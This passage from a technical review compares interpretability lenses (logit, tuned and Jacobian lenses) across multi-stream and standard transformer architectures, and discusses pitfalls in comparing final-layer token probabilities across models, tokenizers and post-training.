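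Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the mixing matters. Replacing B with the identity matrix in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by 1.9 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in layers 0 to 21. Fixing each early matrix at its average over a sample of text raised perplexity by 0.2 per cent. A lens could probably omit the mixing in the upper half and use fixed average matrices in the lower half. However, the researchers kept all the later writes in these tests, so they did not test the lens directly.

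In much smaller models, by contrast, *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that one stream received most of the reads and writes, and its vector grew much longer than those of the other three. Projecting that stream, or the average of the streams, which it dominates, would probably capture most of the prediction. The paper also points out that renumbering the streams, together with their weights, leaves the computation unchanged, so stream 2 in one model has no particular connection with stream 2 in another.

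Similar streams are not always interchangeable either. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an open 781-million-parameter mHC model, set two of its four streams to zero, and then restored one. When they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change in the output, compared with 67 per cent for stream 1, even in layers where the streams looked much alike.

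How a model merges its streams can shape them. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained text-search models with two output heads. When both heads read the average of all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar throughout. When each head read its own half, streams belonging to different heads had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 near the output. These models produce search representations, not next-token predictions, but the result suggests that two language models could have differently organised streams because they merge them differently.

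### Blocks that choose among earlier outputs

Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, has no running sum at all. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team wanted to stop each layer's share of the hidden state from shrinking as the stream grows. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the weights with which block t combines the earlier outputs o_i, where o₀ is the token embedding:

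α_{t,i} = softmax over i of (q_t · RMSNorm(o_i))

Block t reads Σ_i α_{t,i} o_i, and its learned query q_t determines which outputs get the most weight. A lens at layer 10 has all the outputs up to that point but no single hidden state, so it must borrow a query to combine them. Suppose the outputs so far are (3, 0) and (0, 2). A query that weights them equally gives token A a probability of 0.60, while one that weights them 0.2 and 0.8 gives it 0.30, as in the table.

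The closest match to the usual lens would use the query that forms the model's final state, with all later outputs set to zero. The zero vectors would still receive some softmax weight, but this would only shorten the combined vector, and the final RMSNorm cancels the change in length.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with a less resource-intensive version of this design. The model adds up the outputs of each group of four consecutive layers in the ordinary way, and later blocks select among these group totals. Within a group there is a partial sum to project, but a projection that covers several groups still needs a query.

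### Published readings

Few published lens readings cover multi-stream models, and none appears to compare one systematically with a single-stream model. A LessWrong post, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, applied the logit lens to mHC models with four streams, projecting one stream and also sums of streams. It leaves open why different streams gave different tokens in mHC-lite, a variant that needs less compute, but not in mHC.

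*DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides Jacobian lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These lenses correct each state with an average derivative before projecting it, and were fitted on only 25 pieces of text. One version treats the weights that read, write and mix the streams as constants when taking the derivative, while the baseline uses standard derivatives, so this approach also involves a choice about how to handle the streams.

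The earlier DeepSeek V3 has a single stream, so it needs no merge. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used the plain logit lens on V3 to study sums the model computes while processing a row of dots. Repeating the analysis on V4 would require a merge rule, and any difference from the V3 curves could come from that rule as well as the model.

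## The Jacobian lens: a correction computed from the model itself

The Jacobian lenses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash use a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens ignores the later layers, and the tuned lens trains a map to imitate their result. The Jacobian lens is instead calculated from how a small change to a middle hidden state would change the final hidden states. This calculation needs only the model and some ordinary text, which makes it attractive for reading different architectures with the same procedure.

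### From derivatives to a reading

The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which component i of the final state changes as component j of the earlier state changes. Because of attention, a hidden state at position t can affect the final states at t and at every later position t′. The lens averages over these pairs of positions and over many texts:

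J_ℓ = average of ∂h_{L,t′}/∂h_{ℓ,t} over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

With hidden states written as rows, the reading is

jacobian_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(Norm_final(h_ℓ J_ℓᵀ) W_U)

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives exactly the logit lens. In a model with a plain residual sum, the derivative at t′ = t is the identity plus the derivative of the later blocks' summed output. At later positions (t′ > t), only the blocks contribute, because the residual sum is computed separately at each position.

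Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each text, the method runs the model forward once and then backward once for every component of the hidden state. Each backward pass yields one row of each layer's matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If the texts are of equal length and every pair of positions counts equally, this only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the final normalisation cancels.

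The toy models that motivated the tuned lens show which errors J_ℓ can and cannot correct. If the last layer swaps the two components of every state, its derivative is the matrix that swaps them, so the Jacobian lens gives the correct probabilities for both texts. If the last layer always adds (−3, 0), the derivative of that constant is zero and J_ℓ is the identity. The Jacobian lens then gives token A a probability of 0.65, the same as the logit lens, while the model's output gives 0.35. The tuned lens can correct this error because it has a learned offset, which the Jacobian lens lacks.

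### A different target from the next token

The tuned lens targets only the model's prediction for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues want to find the words that a model is poised to output, now or later in the text. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, gives the example of a model that processes "Michael Jordan" and retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear whether the text will need them. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a readout that includes later positions is more likely to show it.

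According to the review, a derivative should also be less likely than a fitted map to show conclusions the model reaches only later, because it measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the model's further steps.

### The comparison on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. Each prompt requires a known intermediate word that appears in neither the text nor the predicted output. They counted the word as recovered at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the recovery rate against log k and scaled the area under the curve so that a lens that always ranked the word first would score 1.

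Carrying a token's column of W_U back through J_ℓ gives a direction in the hidden state for that token. The researchers also tested whether these directions affect the model's output by removing the intermediate word's direction and measuring the change.

| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate word | Best on all six sets | Close on two sets, well behind on four | Behind both, with almost nothing on two sets |
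| Effect of removing its direction, multi-step questions | About twice that of the others | About half | About half |
| Matching the next-token distribution (KL divergence) | Worst through most layers | Between the two through most layers | Best at every layer |

On one multi-step question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards.

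Swapping one intermediate word's direction for another's often changed the answer to match, but the success rate varied by subject. In one experiment, the swap redirected 42 of 48 answers about countries and none of 48 about relations between numbers.

The recovery test excludes the predicted output by design, so a lens that covers tokens beyond the next one has an advantage. The test also counts a word recovered at any layer, so a higher score does not mean that a lens locates the word's first appearance more accurately. According to the review, a Jacobian lens limited to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in these tests, and most of the full Jacobian lens's gain came from later positions. The two lenses' curves can therefore differ because the lenses measure different things.

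Later positions seem to matter less in Qwen3-8B. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the same six kinds of task and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate word reached the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 combinations, compared with 17.1 using only the current position and 15.0 using only later positions. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives raised the average to 22.1. These results include no logit lens for comparison, but they show that the choice of positions can change the count.

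Gurnee and colleagues also found that none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings at layers 0 to 33 of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and the lens's advantage in predicting the next token came from its learned offset, which is the same for every text. If this also holds for Pythia, the common words in the tuned lens's readings of its early layers come mostly from the lens itself.

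### The trial on GPT-2

The 2026 trial on GPT-2 found the opposite order. The Jacobian lens gave the model's own top token a worse rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The trial counts the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the ranks it reports, 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, would make that a narrow loss too. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was 43 at worst.

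A coding mistake is an unlikely explanation. When J_ℓ was replaced with the identity, the code matched the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with direct numerical tests to about one part in a million.

The trial used only 30 sequences to fit the lens, but refitting it on 150 did not change the result. Gurnee and colleagues' lens outperformed both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5 when fitted on as few as ten texts, so the small sample is a weak explanation for the trial's result unless smaller models need more text.

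Leaving out the first positions of each sequence helped much more. Hidden states there are often unusually large because many attention heads attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of content. The early layers' typical rank improved from 8,320 with no positions left out to 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32. A few atypical positions can evidently distort the average, but the Jacobian lens still performed worse at every layer.

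One possible explanation is that GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, which leaves little for a correction to improve. The Jacobian lens is also not mainly meant to predict the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues found it the worst of the three at doing so. These points do not fully explain the trial's second test, which scored the words one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens trailed there by 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small and by 5 to 7 nats in GPT-2 medium. However, the trial did not test whether the lens detects unspoken steps in a computation, which are different from the words that follow in a text. The two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, may also be too small for many of the multi-step questions used with Claude.

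The trial also shows how a rank can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries made the Jacobian lens score better at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Its score had improved because it predicted common tokens, which GPT-2's final bias already favours.

In a separate test on GPT-2 medium, adding a multiple of the identity to J_ℓ improved the lens's next-token readings at every layer. Much of this improvement was inevitable, because a large enough multiple turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens scored 0.275, so the derivatives may add some information there. The difference is small, and parts of the test used only 32 samples.

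### Lenses for open models

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Soon after the method's release, it added interactive readings for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Fitting a lens takes fairly little compute even for large models. According to the review, fitting one on four texts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

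The reviewer's team also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typing-error tests succeeded, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because the model was weaker. On multi-step questions, swapping the intermediate word worked less well than swapping the answer itself, so the result did not show that the model used the intermediate step.

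Released lenses do not all use the same settings. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* uses the same settings for eight models, and *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* adopts them for 24 saved versions of one model. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* and Petrowitsch and colleagues' lens for Qwen3.5-4B use settings that differ from these.

| Model | Target layer | Texts | Opening positions skipped |
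|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Qwen, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models | Second-last | 25 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Second-last | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Last | 1,000 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Last | 300 | 16 |

Qwen3.5-4B is also among the eight models in the first row, so researchers could measure how much the recipe alone changes its readings.

Smaller differences in the code are easy to miss. The developer of the Olmo lenses at first recorded the state entering each layer instead of the state leaving it. The resulting lens still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to a published one, so the error looked like noise. High similarity can also be misleading because the matrices all contain the residual stream's identity term. A randomly initialised Olmo scored 0.51 against the trained model, but 0.008 after the developer subtracted that term.

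### What a common recipe leaves different

The Jacobian lens is computed with the same texts, positions and definition for every model, and its matrix is not trained to match the next-token prediction. The derivative also takes each model's normalisation into account. In a pre-norm model, doubling the length of the hidden state leaves a block's output unchanged but halves the block's derivative, which brings the matrix closer to the identity. In OLMo 2, the MLP receives the hidden state without normalisation, and the normalisation of the MLP's output affects the derivative instead. The same formula therefore applies to both designs, but it doesn't make their matrices equally easy to interpret.

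The choice of target layer can favour one model over another. The lens is defined with the final hidden state as its target, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Stopping early could be a serious mistake for GPT-Neo, since its last layer seems to convert the residual stream into the form that W_U requires. In the toy model whose last layer swaps the components, stopping one layer early makes J_ℓ the identity and leaves both readings wrong.

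The Jacobian lens also ends with each model's own normal output steps, which in Gemma 2 include the logit cap. In GPT-2 small, removing the final bias worsened the lens's median rank at layer 0 from 2,759 to 40,992, so a comparison with Llama still has to allow for that bias.

The model's vocabulary limits which concepts the lens can show. On one Claude prompt, "photosynthesis" appeared only as the fragment "phot". Qwen has a single token for a Chinese phrase meaning "what does it mean", and the reviewer's team saw that token in readings of ambiguous sentences. If another model splits the phrase into several tokens, it might represent the same idea, but the lens might not show it as clearly.

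### The error of an average

The matrix is an average of many derivatives, and the average may describe none of them well. Suppose a toy model's last layer leaves the state unchanged for half of all texts and swaps its two components for the other half. From the state (2, 1), the final probability of A is 0.65 for the first kind of text and 0.35 for the second. The averaged matrix turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), so the Jacobian lens gives 0.50 for both. The logit lens gives 0.65 for both, which is correct for the first kind.

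*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows in four open models that the average Jacobian can differ sharply from the individual Jacobians. It also proves that averaging favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later positions and consistent between texts. If one model's layers depend more on context than another's, more of its computation will cancel out in the average, even if both lenses are computed the same way.

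Yan and colleagues separate the error into two parts. One arises because no linear map can reproduce the curvature of the later layers, and the other because the average derivative may not be the best linear map. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative J_ℓ is the best linear map, equal to the slope of a least-squares regression from the middle state to the average of the current and later final states. The review's contrast between derivatives and regression would then largely disappear. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, partly because of their outlier dimensions, which differ between models.

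In Qwen3-8B, both parts of the error were larger in earlier layers. Sampling adds to the problem there. According to the release notes for *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, shallow layers may not settle even with 1,000 texts. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of Sonnet 4.5 contains little to verbalise or the lens fails to read it. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that such failures can show something about an architecture, because the matrix comes from the model's own computation. To support that conclusion, a study would also have to rule out a poor average as the cause.

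Models that share a base can be compared more closely. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fits one lens to each base model and applies it to the fine-tuned versions, using each version's own W_U. *Silent Dissent* (2026) instead refits Neuronpedia's Gemma lens, which came from the base model, for the instruction-tuned version. Sharing J_ℓ rules it out as a source of differences in readings, but the matrix may no longer describe the later layers accurately if fine-tuning has changed them.

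## Comparing only the final layer's token probabilities

Every lens requires choices, such as which normalisation to apply or which texts to fit a matrix on, and a given choice can suit one architecture better than another. A common way to avoid these choices is to ignore the intermediate layers and compare only the models' output probabilities.

### Why the final layer is comparable

GPT-2, Llama and OLMo 2 are all trained to reduce the same loss, −log p(next token), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Averaged over a large body of text, this loss is lowest when p matches the true frequency of each token in that context. A final probability of 0.3 is therefore an estimate of the same quantity in all three models, however their layers produced it. The loss doesn't include probabilities projected from an intermediate layer, such as layer 10, so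 training doesn't directly fit those to the token frequencies.

Comparing only the final layer's probabilities also makes readout mistakes less likely. GPT-2's final bias, Gemma 2's logit cap and DeepSeek-V4's merging of streams are part of how these models predict, so their effects belong in the result. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured residual stream vectors 4.8 to 20.1 times longer in Pythia and the older EleutherAI model GPT-J than in Llama. The final normalisation removes this difference in scale before the model scores any token.

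The argument applies only to models with the same training objective. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) uses the logit lens on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so its final probabilities don't estimate the same thing as GPT-2's.

### Reasons that researchers give

Few studies, if any, give comparability across architectures as their reason for leaving out intermediate layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how models choose between writing systems, comes fairly close. It limits its logit lens to the last ten layers because intermediate states are not trained to be read by the final unembedding matrix, and early readings can be poorly calibrated. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* cites the same problem but uses the tuned lens instead.

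*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports probabilities alongside logits partly because the absolute scale of logits often differs between models. But it reports them at every layer, and the softmax only partly corrects for the difference in scale. A model with larger logits still produces more extreme probabilities, and training penalizes misplaced confidence only at the last layer.

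Other researchers use output probabilities simply because these suit their question. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of Pythia, OLMo 3, GPT-2 and OLMo 2 to find out when models learn grammar. It compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". By the end of training, Pythia and OLMo 3 both preferred the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. The two families' different designs do not complicate this result, and layerwise readings would have added little to it.

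### What tokenizers change

Two models can assign the same probability to a text and still have different average losses per token, because they divide the text into a different number of tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary usually uses fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict because it contains more of the text, so the average loss per token tends to be higher even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

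The usual remedy for running text is to divide by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

A loss of 3 nats per token is 4.33 bits per token, which is 1.08 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes and 0.87 if they average five.

For a short answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens, or equivalently add their logarithms:

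log P(answer) = Σ_i log p(token i | prompt and earlier tokens)

Some studies avoid the sum by scoring only the first token, as Rana did for answers that the tokenizer splits. This overstates the answer's probability if other words begin with the same token.

The end of an answer can cause a similar problem. "I love book" is wrong as a complete sentence but fine as the start of "I love book clubs", so a model may be right to give "book" a fairly high probability. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues therefore included a closing token, such as a full stop, in each answer. The score then also depends on how likely the model makes it that the sentence ends there, but this affects both word forms.

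Spaces and capital letters also change the token. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " true" and "true" are different tokens. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of nine variants of each label, combining three capitalisations with three prefixes (none, a space or an underscore). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* uses a similar sum for "yes" and "no".

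*Beyond Patching* (2026) includes a task with many acceptable answers, where the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given year. The score is the total probability of the two-digit endings that make the year late enough, minus the total probability of the rest. This works if the tokenizer has a token for each two-digit number. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the same score requires predictions at two positions.

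### A worked example

Suppose two models complete "The capital of Australia is". Model X splits " Canberra" into two tokens, and gives " Can" a probability of 0.40 and "berra" a probability of 0.90 after " Can". Model Y has a single token for " Canberra" and gives it 0.30. For " Sydney", which is one token in both, X gives 0.24 and Y gives 0.20.

| Measure for "Canberra" | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
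| Probability of the first token | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Bits per token | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Bits per byte | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Probability when only "Canberra" and "Sydney" count | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The summed log-probability of X's answer is log 0.40 + log 0.90 = log 0.36. Per token, X's answer seems to take less than half as many bits as Y's, mostly because X's total is divided by two tokens. Dividing each total by the nine bytes of " Canberra" instead gives a much smaller difference.

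The last row renormalises over a fixed set of answers, here the two cities. Canberra's share of their total probability is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60 in X and 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 in Y. The ratio of Canberra to Sydney is therefore the same in both models, which differ only in how much probability they give to other continuations, such as "located". Renormalising can also hide how small the original probabilities were. Probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0002 would give 0.60 as well, although a model with those probabilities would almost never name either city.

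In another test, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues took the geometric mean of a word's token probabilities. Here the mean would be 0.60 for X and 0.30 for Y, so it favours words that a tokenizer splits into easily predicted pieces. Pythia and OLMo 3 use different tokenizers, so comparing these scores between them is riskier than comparing whole-answer probabilities.

All of these measures depend at least partly on the tokenizer. X could also spell "Canberra" letter by letter, so a full calculation would add the probabilities of every way to split the word into tokens. Scoring only the standard split slightly understates the total.

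### Confidence after post-training

Comparing only the final layer's token probabilities is easiest to justify for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Chat models receive further training that rewards good answers, so their final probabilities no longer simply estimate how a text would continue.

Chlenski and colleagues illustrate the change with BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. They measured the log-odds of "true" against "false", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In Qwen 2.5 base models of every size, the typical log-odds stayed near zero whether the correct answer was true or false. In the instruction-tuned versions, the log-odds for the two kinds of question moved further apart as the models got larger. Comparing a base model from one family with a chat model from another would therefore largely measure the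 effect of post-training.

The log-odds also differed among chat models, exceeding 30 in GPT-4.1 but staying below 10 in Llama 3.1 8B. Log-odds of 10 already mean odds of about 22,000 to one.

The same stated confidence can also be more reliable in one model than in another. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* measures this with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the paper sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The table gives this error at the final layer for three instruction-tuned models judging whether news is real or fake.

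| Model | LUN articles | GossipCop articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.016 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.070 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.048 | 0.176 |

The error depends on the articles as well as the model, so a correction fitted on one dataset may not work on another. Comparing two models' accuracy, or correlating their log-odds across many questions, avoids the assumption that equal probabilities are equally reliable in both models.

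### When only the top tokens are available

Many commercial services return log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models return none.

If both answers are on the list, their log-odds are exact. Write z for the normalised final state and u_t for token t's column of the unembedding matrix. In a model without a final bias or a logit cap, the log-probability is

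log P(t) = z · u_t − C

where C depends on the whole vocabulary and cannot be recovered from a short list. It is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(t) − log P(s) = z · (u_t − u_s)

For true-or-false questions, Chlenski and colleagues left out any case in which either model's list lacked a label. This may remove the most confident predictions, because "false" can drop off the list when a model is nearly certain of "true". For questions with more answers, they replaced a missing log-probability with a value slightly below the lowest one observed for that model and benchmark. If the lowest was −10, the replacement would be −10.11, even if the real value was −25.

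Researchers who run open models sometimes keep only the top tokens too, to save storage. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) saves 256 tokens per layer. To calculate the KL divergence between a layer's reading and the final output, it combines the two token lists, gives each missing entry a probability of 10⁻⁹ and renormalises. This substitute probability can dominate the result. If the final output gives a token 0.2 and the earlier layer's list omits it, that token alone contributes about 3.8 nats before renormalisation. If its actual probability at that layer were 0.0001, it would contribute only about 1.5 nats.

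### Are final logits more informative?

An experiment at Apple provides some evidence for preferring the last layer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models 2,400 computer-generated scenes of simple objects and a set of ordinary photographs, and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the images from the models' hidden states or logits.

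The researchers trained tuned lenses to get logits from intermediate layers. In tests on the computer-generated scenes, the logits from any one intermediate layer were almost always significantly worse predictors than the final logits. With hidden states, however, the best layer was consistently an intermediate one, though the last layer was usually about as good. The middle layers therefore contained the information, but projecting them onto the vocabulary lost much of it.

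The next table shows how accurately the probes recovered the object's colour. Guessing would score 0.12. L is the number of layers, which is between 33 and 41, so 2L logits means roughly 66 to 82.

| Information given to the probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Two main answer tokens, tuned lens at every layer | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
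| Two main answer tokens, final layer only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Top 2L final logits | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Top 2L final logits, only 20 visible per answer | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

A probe can recover almost nothing about colour from the final scores of "yes" and "no", but it can recover a good deal from the scores of the same two tokens across all the layers. It does as well or better with an equal number of logits from the final layer alone. A study that compares models only by their final answers to a yes-or-no question therefore misses much of the information in the final layer, and an interface limited to 20 tokens omits some of the rest.

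This is weaker support for the final layer than it may seem. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final prediction, so it may discard image details that do not affect the answer. The probes also measure how much information the logits contain, not whether they mean the same thing in different models.

### Human reading times reverse a result

Using only the final layer can lead to a wrong conclusion if the question concerns something that happens earlier in the network. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* gives a clear example. Psycholinguists had found that larger language models often predict human reading times worse than smaller ones do, and some concluded that large models process language less like people. These studies had looked only at final-layer probabilities.

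Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They used 17 sets of human measurements (though they give the number as 15 in their text). Some measured how long readers looked at each word or took to press a button for the next one. Others came from the MAZE task, in which readers choose the plausible continuation of a sentence, or measured the N400, a change in brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

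For every layer, the researchers used the logit lens to calculate each word's surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log p(w | earlier words)

They added the surprisals of a word's tokens if the tokenizer had split it. A regression then predicted the human measurement from the length and frequency of the word and the two before it, along with the surprisal of those two. The score for a layer is how much the log-likelihood of this regression improves when it also includes the current word's surprisal. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over all the models:

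| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| MAZE, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, Federmeier and colleagues' data | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

Early layers fitted these reading times best, while later layers fitted MAZE times and this N400 dataset best. With only the last layer, the effect of model size was mixed, as in the earlier studies. With each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones. However, larger models still fitted MAZE times for the Natural Stories texts worse.

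Picking the best layer could favour large models because they have more layers to choose from. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, and the highest of 64 noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of six. To check this, the researchers counted how many internal layers beat the best last-layer score in the same family. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80 per cent did, so the result does not depend on a few layers that scored high by chance. Pythia was less consistent, and on the Dundee data none of Pythia 1B's internal layers beat the family's best last-layer score.

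Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested the choice of layer more strictly. They used 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families and eye-tracking data from 504 people reading English as a second language, 276 with high vocabulary scores and 228 with low ones. For each of 12 texts, they chose a layer using the other 11. That layer generally predicted gaze durations on the remaining text slightly better than the last layer did.

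The advantage of early layers may partly reflect what a lens can decode from them. Using the tuned lens, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from earlier layers was closer to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the one before it. They suggest that readers with limited working memory also make limited use of context. Or the early states may already contain more context than the lens can recover, in which case its crude predictions happen to resemble human reading. The scores compare every layer's decoded predictions with the same human data, so they show which ones fit that data but not whether the model predicts those words at that depth.

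The finding was also weaker outside English. In tests of five multilingual models on 13 languages, an earlier layer did best in 55 of 66 settings, but larger models still did worse in several languages.

### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

Models with similar final probabilities can also base their answers on different things. Chlenski and colleagues studied this by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 BoolQ questions, to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one.

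They measured agreement between two models in two ways. Prediction agreement is the squared correlation, r², between the models' log-odds across all the questions. To measure attribution agreement, they deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt, recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, and correlated those changes between the two models. Two models could give the same answers but rely on different sentences.

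The median prediction agreement was 0.718, and the median attribution agreement was 0.451. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution agreement to 0.168. Repeated measurements gave an attribution agreement of at least 0.913, so noise explains little of the gap.

Some of the gap between prediction agreement and attribution agreement comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false". Two models that both separate true from false statements will have correlated log-odds, even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. Among the "true" questions, median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among the "false" questions, it was 0.407 and 0.429. When the researchers kept only questions that both models answered correctly, attribution agreement was higher than prediction agreement. The overall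 figures therefore show that matching answers are poor evidence of matching reasons, but not that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

The researchers applied the logit lens to every layer of four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B to see where agreement arises. They matched layers by relative depth and used 500 questions and 2,105 sentence deletions.

| Relative depth | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement |
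|---|---|---|
| First half | Low | Below about 0.08 |
| About 0.55 to 0.7 | Rising | Rising sharply |
| Later layers | Higher than attribution agreement | Still rising |
| Output | 0.65 (median from the main test) | About 0.40 |

Squared correlation ignores a fixed offset and a constant difference in scale, so neither a final bias nor a residual stream with a larger norm can explain the low early agreement by itself. But the log-odds at these layers are still computed with W_U, which may not be sensitive to the relevant directions this early in the network. A small check with tuned lenses gave similar curves, though each lens was trained only once.

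A measure that does not use W_U gave very different results. The researchers also recorded how far each deletion moved the normalised hidden state in any direction. Agreement between models on the size of these movements was between 0.65 and 0.85 through most of the network, and fell to about 0.51 at the output. The models may therefore respond to the same deletions well before the lens shows any agreement. Some of this agreement could be trivial, because deleting a long sentence is likely to cause a large change in any model.

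### Contrasts within each model

Several methods keep some information about the layers without directly comparing lens readings between models. One is to compare two conditions within each model, then check whether the difference has the same sign in other models. Liu used this approach to find correct mid-layer answers that Llama and Pythia override in later layers.

Hayakawa and Saggion's comparison of readers works in the same way. They summarised each model by the average relative depth of its layers, weighted by how well each layer's surprisal predicted gaze duration. For highly proficient readers, this average was 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.52 in OLMo 2 7B. The difference could come from the models or from how well the lens suits them, but within each model, both groups of readers are compared using the same surprisal values. When the researchers counted only the first look at a word,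 the average was greater for less proficient readers in 10 of the 12 models. The difference averaged 0.024, but its direction was fairly consistent across four model families.

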